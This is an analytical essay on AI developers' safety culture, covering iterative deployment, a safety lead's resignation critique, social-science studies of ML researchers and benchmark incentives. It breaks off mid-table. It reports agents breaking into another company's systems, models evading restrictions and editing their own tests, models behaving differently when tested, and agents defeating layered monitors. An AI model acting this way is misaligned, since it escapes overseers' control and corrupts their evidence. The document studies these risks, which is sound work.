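Suppose there are also rare failures, with a loss of 1,000 units once in 1,000 releases, a loss of 10,000 units once in 10,000 releases, and so on. Each additional size of loss adds one unit to the average loss per release, so the verdict on trial and error depends on how large the losses can get.

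| Largest possible loss (units) | Average result per release (units) |
|---|---|
| 20 | +4 |
| 1,000 | +3 |
| 10,000 | +2 |
| 100,000 | +1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 |
| 10,000,000 | −1 |

If losses have no upper limit, no finite amount of learning can make up for the risk. The developer would not learn this from its own experience, because after 100 releases there is still about a 90 percent chance that none of the rare failures has occurred. In that case, its records will show an average gain of around 4 units. Managers who conclude that the method is safe are judging a bet by its outcome, which is the mistake that the hindsight neglect task tests for.

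Wildavsky would reasonably object that the table leaves out the losses from not releasing. If a small failure today exposes a flaw that would have caused a million-unit loss next year, the release is worth far more than 10 units. But this holds only if small failures resemble large ones (assumption 3) and the developer fixes the flaw in time.

Parameter sweeps on small models meet all of these conditions. The model can't do much, the results arrive within hours or days, and the team can delete it. Chatbots meet them less well. A company can withdraw the model, and each conversation is mostly separate, but the company cannot undo harm to someone who followed bad advice. Agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, can fail every condition, and switching one off does not reverse what it has done to other people's machines.

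### The dispute over iterative deployment

OpenAI's case for iterative deployment resembles Wildavsky's. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, argued in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that gradual releases give society time to adapt and give developers a tight feedback loop. There is some evidence that developers learn things from releases that they would not have predicted. In *Lessons Learned on Language Model Safety and Misuse* (2022), Miles Brundage and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the company had prepared for political disinformation when it released GPT-3. The misuse it found also included spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play, neither of which had been prominent in its risk assessments.

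Releases serve other purposes too. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told Kantrowitz that the company has to see how people use the technology to develop it further. He was explaining a product strategy, which a release can serve even if people learn little about safety from it.

David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current rules for dangerous capabilities and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches before resigning after three and a half years at the company. *The Atlantic* published his essay, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, on 3 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that trial and error "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures are growing as systems become more capable. Greater capability adds rows at the bottom of the table.

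Headlines emphasised Robinson's statement that "the time for trial and error is over". In the essay, he says this is true if companies can no longer rely on learning from mistakes afterwards, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* shows. In a radio interview transcribed in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said that trial and error had worked well for chatbots but that agents need far more rigour. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

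He asks for two changes. First, developers should run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of protection, so that one person's error cannot cause a disaster. He wants companies to draw on outside expertise to do this. He wrote, in a passage reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, that as far as he knew he had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had worked on making aircraft or reactors safe. Second, before developers build significantly more capable systems, they need new science to ensure that models behave well when nobody is watching.

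Robinson wants "something much closer to perfection the first time", as quoted in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*. This severe standard is close to the trial without error that Wildavsky thought impossible. Airlines did not meet it at first. Kroll and colleagues cite an aviation saying that checklists are written in blood, meaning that airlines often adopted a precaution only after a crash. So the industries Robinson admires became safe largely through trial and error, with accidents that were terrible but limited. An AI developer can use what they learned without repeating the accidents, provided the lessons fit its own work.

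Robinson is not a programmer, as Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* points out. His job was to find out from technical staff what a model did and explain it to the public. He is therefore a good witness to the pace of launches and to who works at the company, but a weaker one on whether a particular way of training models is dangerous.

OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a spokesperson also mentioned tighter security for research and testing, more work with outside testers and better live monitoring. The company did pause some training in 2026 and shelved a planned release. *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (Infobae,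 2026) reports that Robinson told the journalist Ezra Klein that OpenAI kept publishing warnings about dangerous models while continuing to train and deploy them. Both accounts may be accurate. A company that pauses after an agent has escaped is still learning from error, and the pause does not show that it knew beforehand how much capability it could manage.

Altman has defended the general principle more openly than the statement did. According to TechSpot's *Sam Altman says the world should accept some "bad things" happening* (2026), when Politico asked him how OpenAI's approach to safety differs from its rival Anthropic's, he said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits. He also told *Fortune* that a 10 percent chance of AI destroying humanity by the end of the decade would be unacceptable, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is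 no existential threat*. These remarks are consistent, because Altman accepts bounded losses and rejects unbounded ones, which matches the recommendation in the table. But a developer has to decide whether to run a trial before it knows which kind of failure the trial will produce.

Brundage, who left OpenAI in October 2024, now regrets helping to spread the term "iterative deployment." Responding to Robinson's essay, he wrote that the practice may briefly have made sense in the days of GPT-3 but no longer does, because people have linked many deaths to AI and the industry is approaching risks of extinction. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon told him not to regret it, arguing that if developers have now learned that the method is too dangerous to take much further, they learned this by using it.

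This defence is clever and has some merit. The break-in at Hugging Face did far less harm than a similar failure by a stronger model might have done, and Altman has said it caused OpenAI's biggest change of direction on safeguards. But by roon's argument, any failure would count as a success as long as someone survives to learn from it. The argument also depends on developers acting on what they learn, which roon does not address.

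In the same exchange, Brundage narrowed his complaint. He agrees that developers should learn from experience what they cannot learn otherwise, but he objects to companies releasing products with flaws they already know about, which speeds up sales without speeding up learning. He also thinks the phrase gave people an excuse to be sloppy. This criterion is better than a general position for or against trial and error because an auditor could apply it. Before a release, the developer would write down what it expects to learn and why it can't learn that in a less risky way. If customer demand is the only reason for the release, it may still be justified, but the developer shouldn't call it a safety measure.

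Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, agreed with the core of Robinson's criticism, that professional safety engineering is not well enough established in AI. He thinks the practices of a year earlier suited the models of 2025 but are no longer sufficient. His agreement is significant because he is a current employee. If practices can become inadequate within a year, a company that waits for incidents before updating them will usually act too late.

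### Whether safety engineering carries over to AI

Robinson assumes that people from aviation and nuclear power have the skills AI companies need. In *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023), David Manheim gave reasons to expect difficulties. Most safety cultures rest on routines such as checklists and drills, which deal with dangers that workers face now. People keep paying attention to a danger when they live with it or when a failure would hurt them. Many AI risks are rare, lie in the future and fall mostly on outsiders, so staff see little evidence that a routine works. AI researchers also disagree about what the risks are, and they take their habits from universities, where few people think of their work as hazardous, and from start-ups, which prize speed.

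Manheim's remedies include audits, attempts by testers to make a system fail, and structured searches for future hazards. The first part of his argument has weakened since 2023. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models tried to get around restrictions or behaved similarly. Staff can build routines around dangers that occur this often. But the worst outcomes remain as rare and distant from daily work as Manheim said.

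Kroll and colleagues are more confident that older lessons apply, because they attribute accidents to organizational causes. They list permanent rush, poor internal controls and a reluctance to hear bad news as conditions that precede disasters in any industry. Because permanent rush is one of these conditions, Robinson's description of a company sprinting between launches should cause concern even without a theory of AI.

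One of their cases also applies closely to iterative deployment. When Boeing added a new subsystem to the 737 MAX-8 airliner, it told regulators that the subsystem's good record on a military tanker was enough to show that it was safe. The airliner's version differed in important ways that the company did not explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. A developer makes a similar argument when it treats years of uneventful chatbot releases as evidence that its agents are safe to release, since that record belongs to a different system.

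But Kroll and colleagues go too far when they reject questions of risk "from AI" itself and consider only how components and people interact. The nature of the components matters for redundancy, Robinson's preferred remedy. Suppose three monitors watch an agent, and each misses one dangerous action in 100. If the misses are independent, all three will miss the same action one time in a million. But if one dangerous action in 1,000 exploits a weakness they share, all three will miss at least one in 1,000. Kroll and colleagues also criticise organizations that multiply small probabilities this way and then ignore the result.

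With an aircraft, the shared weakness is usually an accident of design. In the radio interview, Robinson gave the example of a tired mechanic who ticks the wrong box. A second check will probably catch his mistake, because the mistake has nothing to do with the check. A capable agent pursuing a goal, however, may look for an action that gets past every check. Airports also face people like this, and they handle them through security, which assumes an intelligent opponent. A developer would need expertise in both accident prevention and security, and security is harder when the opponent may soon be better at breaking out than the staff are at keeping it in.

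Mowshowitz takes this worry further. He welcomes Robinson's proposals, and he doubts rules can work without a strong safety culture, because determined companies will find ways around them. But he thinks ordinary safety engineering is what developers needed six months ago and would not be enough for superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at nearly everything. If such a system could defeat any containment, its developer could not rely on more layers of protection and would need confidence in its goals before switching it on.

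Mowshowitz overstates his distance from Robinson when he describes Robinson's worries as mundane. Robinson said in the radio interview that he worries most about a system that people can't shut down, though he thinks this is some way off. He also told Klein that alignment is an unsolved scientific problem that more engineering effort will not fix. Robinson and Mowshowitz differ mainly over timing, and therefore over whether nuclear-style precautions are worth a large part of a company's attention now. The precautions seem worth having on either view because, even if they cannot contain a superintelligence, they make it less likely that a weaker model will do serious damage while researchers work on the harder problem.

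That research will involve trial and error, since nobody has a theory that could replace the experiments. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports Robinson's concern that a model may recognize a test, behave well in it and act differently once in use. To study this, scientists have to train models that might do it and see what happens. They can keep the possible loss small and the trial reversible by using the weakest model that shows the behaviour, cutting it off from outside networks and deleting it afterwards. Reliable feedback is harder to get, because a model that hides the behaviour well will produce the same results as one that doesn't have it.

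## Fieldwork, interviews and surveys among machine learning researchers

Much of the dispute over iterative deployment relies on what executives, critics and former staff say about how AI researchers work. Social scientists have studied this more directly by observing or questioning researchers. They have covered university laboratories, start-ups and established technology companies, but have done almost no research on frontier developers.

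### What AI builders count as work

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe began studying AI laboratories in the 1980s. The people she watched built expert systems, programs that held a specialist's knowledge as explicit facts and rules. They interviewed specialists, such as doctors, and turned the answers into code. Forsythe described what they meant by "work" in *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993).

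The system builders Forsythe studied counted designing and programming systems as real work. Meetings, e-mail and keeping the laboratory running took up much of their time, but they tended to leave these out when they described their jobs. Forsythe argued that they treated specialists in the same way, recording what an expert could state in an interview and missing what the expert did without mentioning it. The finished systems tended to "fall off the knowledge cliff", as the builders put it, failing abruptly on cases just outside those they had planned for. The builders considered this a purely technical problem, but Forsythe thought the builders' unstated assumptions had helped to cause it. She can only be partly right, because a system of hand-written rules would probably have been brittle even if its builders had watched the experts closely.

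Few people build expert systems now, but her observation about work still matters for safety. If today's researchers make a similar distinction, they don't count reading old logs or writing up a failed run as real work, and will do these tasks last when they are busy. The distinction also limits what interviews can show, because AI researchers who are asked what they do will describe the parts they consider worth mentioning.

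### Watching people build models

In *Pixels and Weights*, Engdahl (2025) observed and interviewed researchers in several computer vision laboratories. He found that their daily work was largely "pipeline welding", or joining data, code and existing models until the whole system ran. The resulting models were opaque even to the researchers who had built them. They made sense of the models together, partly by trading tricks and hacks. This supports the comparison with molecular biologists, who also rely on skills passed on in person. It also suggests that much of what a laboratory knows about a model's odd behaviour may exist only in conversation, so other teams cannot look it up.

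*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes how three developers at a private American university used a large language model to build a chatbot that advises lecturers on teaching. Szymanski observed the developers for 70.8 hours over 12 weeks in 2025, read their internal messages, and interviewed both them and the teaching experts who helped them.

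The developers wanted the experts to write model conversations for training and testing, but the experts were short of time and tired of the repetitive task. The developers therefore found workarounds and added artificial examples. They and the experts worked out what counted as a good answer as the project went along. The developers scored the chatbot by combining expert reviews, their own judgement and ratings from another language model.

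This is a sensible way to build a teaching aid, but it does not satisfy assumption 1, that normal operation is specified, because the team was still writing the specification while it tested the product. The same habit would be more worrying in a test for dangerous abilities, where staff who can revise the criteria after seeing a result may convince themselves that the model passed. Szymanski and colleagues did not study such a test, and three people at a university are a poor guide to how a company with published safety frameworks would act.

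The sociologist Hoffman observed how members of neighbouring AI laboratories talked about basic and applied science. Sometimes they kept the two apart, sometimes they swapped the labels, and sometimes they treated the distinction as meaningless. This is mostly harmless in a university, but at a developer whose safety rules take effect when research becomes a product, staff who can relabel their work can also change when the rules apply, which would undermine assumption 5.

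### Benchmarking as a sport

*AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) begins its history of benchmarks at Bell Labs in the 1960s, where two researchers, Highleyman and Kamentsky, asked 50 people to handwrite the alphabet and the ten digits. Highleyman then offered copies of the 1,800 characters to anyone working on machines that read handwriting. One method, whose inventors had reported 78.4 percent accuracy, got only 19.6 percent of these characters right. The paper draws on historical cases, so its evidence is more about how the field's habits arose than about what researchers now think of them.

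From 1986, the American defence research agency DARPA made shared tests a condition of its AI funding, and a government standards body ran them. One participant compared this to being back in first grade. Some laboratories nevertheless came to evaluate their own systems every hour, and others joined the tests without any DARPA money. In 2006, Netflix offered a million dollars for a 10 percent improvement in its film recommendations. Tens of thousands of teams entered, and in the last hours some kept refreshing the public leaderboard. Netflix never used the winning system, which combined 104 algorithms, because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering effort.

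Orr and Kang argue that this kind of competition gives a thinner picture of the world because it neglects whatever is hard to measure. The handwriting case also shows the benefit, since a shared test exposed a claim that would otherwise have been accepted. A benchmark is therefore a strong form of organized scepticism, but only for claims about what it measures.

Interviews suggest that people outside research trust benchmarks less. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks in their work or had decided against them. Academics generally accepted benchmarks as measures of research progress. People working on products and policy often found them inadequate for real decisions, even when their own organization had designed the test. Nineteen interviews can only give impressions, but the difference matters at a frontier developer,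 where researchers may hand a score to a manager who has to decide on a release.

### Support for responsible AI work

Fahimi and colleagues, who applied the term "tinkering" to computer scientists, interviewed ten senior computer scientists in Europe to find out why research on fair algorithms remains so mathematical even though critics keep asking for more attention to society. Most of the ten belonged to one EU-funded project, of which the interviewers had inside knowledge.

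The framework comes from the sociologist Joan Fujimura, who had studied cancer laboratories. Research is "doable", in her sense, only if the experiment, the laboratory and the wider world of funders, journals and regulators fit together. Scientists achieve this fit through "articulation work", the planning, scheduling and coordination that make other work possible. The ten computer scientists were open to working with social scientists, and some did. But they also had to win grants, hire staff, find usable data and keep publishing papers, and these demands pulled them back towards what their discipline expected.

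A researcher who wants to search for hazards before a training run may also need time in the schedule, access to the model and a manager who counts the search as progress. Identifying these needs is more useful for safety than complaining that researchers do not care, because a developer can meet them without changing anybody's values.

The broadest evidence on companies comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025, all involving people working in industry. "Responsible AI" covers fairness, privacy, transparency and safety, among other things. Interviews were used in 106 of the studies, surveys in 28 and workshops in 26. Only three reported contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches and questions people while they work, and two reported controlled experiments.

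Practice seems to have improved. In early studies, developers found biases by chance or reacted to public scandals, and one company told its staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful biases. In later studies, more companies had specialised staff, regular tests and internal databases of user-reported failures. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought AI ethics had become more important. Engineers have traditionally neglected documentation, but for some staff, doing it well now counts in performance reviews.

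More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give this work lower priority than building and releasing systems. Practitioners said they had too little time to evaluate systems before launch, and that managers resisted when their work would delay a launch. Some said colleagues avoided this work and chose better-resourced projects. Start-ups generally did worse than large companies.

The 120 papers provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. All nine reviewers had also published studies of the kind they were reviewing, and five work at Microsoft. Many interviewees held jobs in responsible AI, and people in most jobs think they need more staff. The same complaint would be more convincing from engineers who build the models. But the complaint persists over six years and the practitioners give specific examples, so it is probably more than ordinary grumbling. It also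 fits Kroll and colleagues' warning about permanent rush.

### The AI safety community as an epistemic culture

In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton described people who work on catastrophic risks from AI as an epistemic community, with shared values and their own shared ways of producing knowledge. The community has its roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and in the study of threats to humanity's survival. The Princeton group examined the online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions through which newcomers learn which questions matter and what a good answer looks like. According to a Princeton CITP notice for a talk by Ahmed, members of the community now work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organizations. Safety staff at a frontier developer may therefore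 bring standards of evidence from outside the company.

The Princeton group were not neutral observers. Their paper appeared in a critical special issue, which Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* discusses together with papers on the promise of an AI utopia and on robot rights. Describing how a community reaches its beliefs also doesn't show whether those beliefs are true. Particle physicists, for example, have a distinctive culture, and they discovered the top quark. In 2024 the safety community relied heavily on forecasts and argument, but developers have since recorded many incidents of models evading restrictions, so direct evidence now supports some of the community's claims.

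People inside or close to the community have made similar criticisms. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 safety researchers and asked each what mistakes the community had made. They cited relying too much on theoretical argument, being too insular and not thinking independently enough, among other mistakes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual world, safety researchers escaped academia's burdens but may have lost some of its strengths. Slow, hostile peer review is arguably both a burden and a strength. Drexler, a longtime writer on advanced technology, objects to the assumption, which he says "approaches dogma", that every sufficiently capable system will resemble an animal with its own drives. If he is right, safety staff may search hard for scheming models and overlook less dramatic failures.

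Researchers also disagree about what counts as AI safety research. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that it is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They regret the tendency to limit it to catastrophic risks from future systems and the growing tendency to treat it as a branch of safety engineering. Their broad definition is useful inside a company, where a narrow one can leave no one responsible for ordinary harms.

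### Whether safety and capability staff accept the same evidence

No public study seems to have compared safety staff with capability staff, who try to make models more powerful, inside one frontier developer. The two groups probably have much in common, since many of their members have the same training, use the same tools and move between teams. But they have to answer different questions, and data that is good evidence for answering one question can be poor evidence for answering another.

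Suppose Ines, who found that a colleague's model was editing its own tests, read 40 records and found tampering in three. That is weak evidence of how often the model tampers, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 20 percent, but it is enough to show that the training method can produce tampering. A capability researcher who wants a larger sample before changing the training method and a safety researcher who wants to restrict the model today may both be reasoning well. They will still clash unless the company has decided whether access to the model depends on how often tampering happens or on whether it can happen at all.

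People who share a goal can still have such conflicts. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who build or oversee AI systems against human trafficking. All of them wanted to stop exploitation, but they came from police work, business, research and support for survivors, and they differed over what counted as evidence or harm. For example, a pattern in online advertisements may help an investigator find victims, but the same pattern appears in advertisements for consensual sex work and can expose people to surveillance. This is only an analogy for AI companies, but it helps show that a disagreement over evidence need not mean one side lacks commitment.

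Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, argues that AI ethics work gives quantified evidence more power than people's accounts of their own experience. A company with the same bias would side with capability staff, who can usually point to a score, over safety staff warning about something that has not happened yet.

Unfamiliarity with AI safety concepts may also divide researchers. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as avoiding shutdown. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such concepts. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people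 who are already worried may look for them.

### Surveys and a staff letter

No frontier developer seems to have published a staff survey on safety culture, and no outside researcher seems to have carried one out. Such a survey would cover whether staff report their own mistakes, whether anything happens when they do, and whether they have seen someone stop a risky experiment.

The existing surveys don't cover safety culture in researchers' own workplaces, such as whether managers listen to bad news. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues for their opinions on the future of AI. The respondents broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserves higher priority.

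For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53. Some worried that relying on the company's model would weaken the skills they need to check the model's work, which is a safety concern even though the study was mainly about productivity. Anthropic studied its own staff and chose what to publish, but the study shows that a frontier developer can question its employees and release the answers without obvious damage.

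According to Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, a report for the US State Department found that many people working in AI were concerned about its safety. The consultancy Gladstone AI, which wrote the report, had spoken to more than 200 people, but these included officials and outside experts as well as company staff. Conversations like these can help identify a problem, but not measure how common it is.

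The staff letter "Pacing the Frontier", from July 2026, has the same limitation, because its signers selected themselves. If 200 people at a company of 4,000 sign a letter, at least 5 percent of the staff were willing to sign it. The share who agree with it could be far higher, since signing may seem risky, or hardly higher. The letter is still meaningful evidence, because people seldom criticise their own industry in public without a reason. But it cannot replace a survey of safety culture, since an engineer may want the industry to slow down even if she finds her own team willing to hear about errors, and the reverse is equally possible.

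### How limited access affects the evidence

Most of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed concern older kinds of machine learning, such as systems that score loan applicants. They consider it unclear whether the findings apply to developers of the largest models, so using this literature to describe those developers is extrapolation. They name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as places that researchers still need to study.

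Some findings are more likely than others to apply to frontier developers. Pressure to meet deadlines and publish affected both academics and company staff, so it very likely also affects companies racing their rivals. The shortage of money for responsible AI work may not apply, because frontier developers have dedicated safety teams and very large budgets. It is unclear whether start-ups' difficulties apply to companies that employ thousands of people but still think of themselves as start-ups.

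Limited access also means that outsiders hear from spokespeople, who have permission to talk, and from former employees like Robinson. Contented staff have little reason to speak publicly, and worried staff who want to keep their jobs have good reason not to. Former employees' accounts may therefore overstate the problems, while official accounts probably understate them, and averaging the two would not give a reliable answer.

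The habits that matter most for safety are also the hardest to learn about from outside. A former employee remembers a dramatic argument over a launch much better than the afternoon when somebody fixed a training script and told no one. Forsythe's experience suggests that current employees might not mention such a fix in an interview either. To learn about it, an observer would have to be there, or at least read the team's messages and training records, as Szymanski did with the chatbot team.

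Deng and colleagues recommend longer studies of this kind, with researchers embedded in companies if necessary. They also warn that when a company pays for an outside assessment and sets its terms, the work is not truly independent. An embedded researcher would face similar pressure. Before starting, she would need a written agreement that lets the company remove trade secrets from her report but not unwelcome findings. Staff would also need to know that their managers will never see her notes.

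## Counts of papers and benchmarks that show what the field rewards

People who cannot observe a frontier developer from inside can still count the papers its field publishes. Researchers write papers to persuade reviewers who are also researchers, so a large sample of papers shows what people in the field expect to get credit for. Very often this is a higher benchmark score.

### How a shared score became the test of progress

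*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides a benchmark into four parts. The learning problem is what the model has to predict. The dataset is split into training and evaluation portions. The metric scores the model's answers, and a public leaderboard ranks models by that score. In MNIST, for example, the problem is to identify a handwritten digit from a small greyscale image, and the metric is the share of correct answers. The best methods now reach about 99.87 percent.

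The score is an average over the evaluation examples:

error = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here f(x) is the model's answer to example x, y is the correct answer, and ℓ measures how far apart they are. This average is a good estimate of how the model would do on new examples from the same source if the evaluation data are independent of the model, the examples are independent draws from that source, and there are enough of them. Any larger conclusion, such as that the model understands images or is safe to release, needs further assumptions, which Freiesleben and Zezulka want researchers to state and defend.

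Benchmarks began as a way for a funder to check what its grants were producing. Koch and Peterson traced their history in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), using interviews, archives and publication data. From the 1960s the defence agency DARPA gave a few elite laboratories large grants with few conditions. Some of its managers could not judge the technical work, and the grantees avoided embarrassing one another in front of them. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, the managers judged progress partly by how nervous a speaker looked.

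In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a competition. Whoever scored highest on unseen recordings would win the grant, and all competitors would have to share their methods. This became the common task framework. Linguists had dismissed statistical models as "dumb engineering", and years of argument had not settled whether they were right. In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical model from the company BBN narrowly beat a system of hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon University. The next year it won decisively.

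The method spread to other parts of AI, and conferences began to run contests without DARPA. Koch and Peterson report that a state-of-the-art result eventually became necessary, though not sufficient, for publication at the main machine learning venues. That is probably too strong as a general rule, since these venues also accept theory, but it describes what an author with a new method has to show.

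### The monoculture thesis

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks helped turn AI research into an "epistemic monoculture", a field that is very productive but pursues almost only one approach, which is building ever larger deep learning models (scaling).

They attribute the narrowing to researchers' incentives. If researchers need a record score for a paper, their safest plan is to make a small improvement to the method that holds the record. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet image recognition contest by more than ten percentage points. Its design closely resembled that of a 1989 network, but it had about 60 million adjustable numbers, compared with about 10,000 in the older one. Researchers learned that larger networks and datasets brought higher scores. Technology companies had the most chips and data, and scaling was a more predictable investment for them than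 searching for new ideas.

Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, add that the choice of method also changes how researchers test methods. Deep learning does best with plenty of data and computing power, and as it rose, researchers increasingly judged all methods under those conditions. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a related preprint, argues that deep learning models are so opaque that reviewers struggle to judge them by anything except their scores, which makes the scores matter even more.

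Older papers used learning curves, graphs that show how accuracy grows with the number of training examples. A method that learned from few examples looked good on such a graph even if another method eventually overtook it. Tables of final accuracy largely replaced these graphs, which made efficiency harder to reward. A method that is slightly less accurate but fails more predictably could be overlooked in the same way.

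There is good evidence that the field has narrowed, but weaker evidence about why. Koch and Peterson estimated publication rates for different methods from 1993 to 2018. Deep learning papers increased sharply after 2013, while the other methods stayed roughly level and so shrank as a share of the field. Benchmarks may have crowded out alternatives, or researchers may have moved to a method that worked better. Several families of methods had competed on benchmarks for about 25 years before AlexNet, so shared benchmarks don't produce a monoculture by themselves. Koch and Peterson also attribute much of the shift to graphics chips, large datasets and corporate money.

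A monoculture can both harm and help safety. A weakness in the common design may be present in every developer's models, but a monitoring technique that works on one company's model is also more likely to work on its rivals'.

### What benchmarks do well

AI research badly needed benchmarks. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* says of them, "They shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." Statisticians recommend restricting access to evaluation data, because people who can keep testing against it will eventually fit their methods to its quirks. Machine learning researchers put the data on the internet and competed over it for years, yet many of the improvements were real.

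Benchmarks make it easy to compare methods. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recounts that in the late 1980s a graduate student, David Aha, created a repository from which anyone could download datasets. A researcher could then test a new method against old ones without collecting data or recreating someone else's experimental setup. Researchers can also correct errors quickly, at least where the method and the data are public, because a rival can rerun a benchmark in an afternoon, whereas peer reviewers may take months to find a weak argument.

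Benchmarks also make researchers less dependent on reputation, which is close to Merton's norm of universalism. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher, recalls in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that deep learning carried a stigma until striking results on ImageNet began to change people's minds. A safety culture could use tests in the same way. If a junior employee can run a test that shows a senior colleague's safeguard failing, she does not have to win an argument about who knows best.

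### What papers and datasets reveal

*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), by Koch, Denton and colleagues, tracked dataset use from 2015 to 2020 in the research communities that work on particular tasks. These communities concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets and often borrowed them from other tasks. Twelve institutions had introduced the datasets behind more than half of the recorded uses. If a popular dataset leaves something out, a whole community may fail to notice that its models handle it badly.

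*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022) is a study by Abeba Birhane and colleagues of what authors say in favour of their own work. The researchers took 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read more than 3,500 sentences and recorded which values each paper promoted. Two people annotated 40 percent of the papers. Their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, according to Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022).

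Performance was the most common value, appearing in 87 percent of the papers in a 2021 version of the study, according to *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022). Fifteen percent of the papers connected the project to a need in society, and 1 percent discussed a way it might do harm.

The study shows that for a decade researchers could write some of the field's most admired papers without mentioning hazards, so nobody had much reason to practise looking for them. It does not show that the authors were indifferent to harm. Someone who proves a theorem about an optimization method may have no particular harm to discuss. The most recent papers date from 2019, when language models were far weaker, and NeurIPS did not begin asking authors about the broader impact of their work until 2020.

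In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) studied the construct validity of language model benchmarks, which is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. They searched 46,114 conference papers by keyword and found 2,189 candidates. They used a language model to narrow these to 522, from which 29 expert reviewers chose and examined 445 that introduced a new benchmark for language models or substantially changed an old one.

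About 78 percent of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested. Definitions in alignment benchmarks were especially likely to be contested, because these benchmarks measure things like "harmlessness". Fewer than one in ten papers used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4 percent offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid. Only 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

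A benchmark can have flaws that aren't apparent from its name. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is weak evidence of how well the model handles large numbers, which language models struggle with.

The review involved a good deal of judgement, and when two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, their average agreement was only moderate, at 0.52. The sample also excludes tests that companies keep private, which may be better or worse. Still, many of the weaknesses are simple omissions that take little judgement to identify, and they also affect tests designed to measure safety.

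### How the best of 27 variants gains from luck

A valid test can mislead when a company takes it many times and publishes only its best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into a score for each model. Singh and colleagues assembled records of about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers.

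Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several model variants in private and withdraw the scores they did not want. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4 in 2025. Singh and colleagues could not see how those variants scored, but one can calculate how much a company could gain by reporting only the best score, even if all 27 were equally good.

Each score is the model's true level plus some luck, because it depends on which people happened to vote. The standard error is the typical size of that luck. A single variant has about a 2 percent chance of scoring at least two standard errors above its true level. With 27 variants, the chance that at least one does so is 46 percent, and the luckiest one scores, on average, almost exactly two standard errors too high.

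Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four models from other developers scored between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way. If these are the usual 95 percent margins, the standard error was about 11 points.

| Equally good variants tested | Average luck in the best score (standard errors) | In points |
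|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
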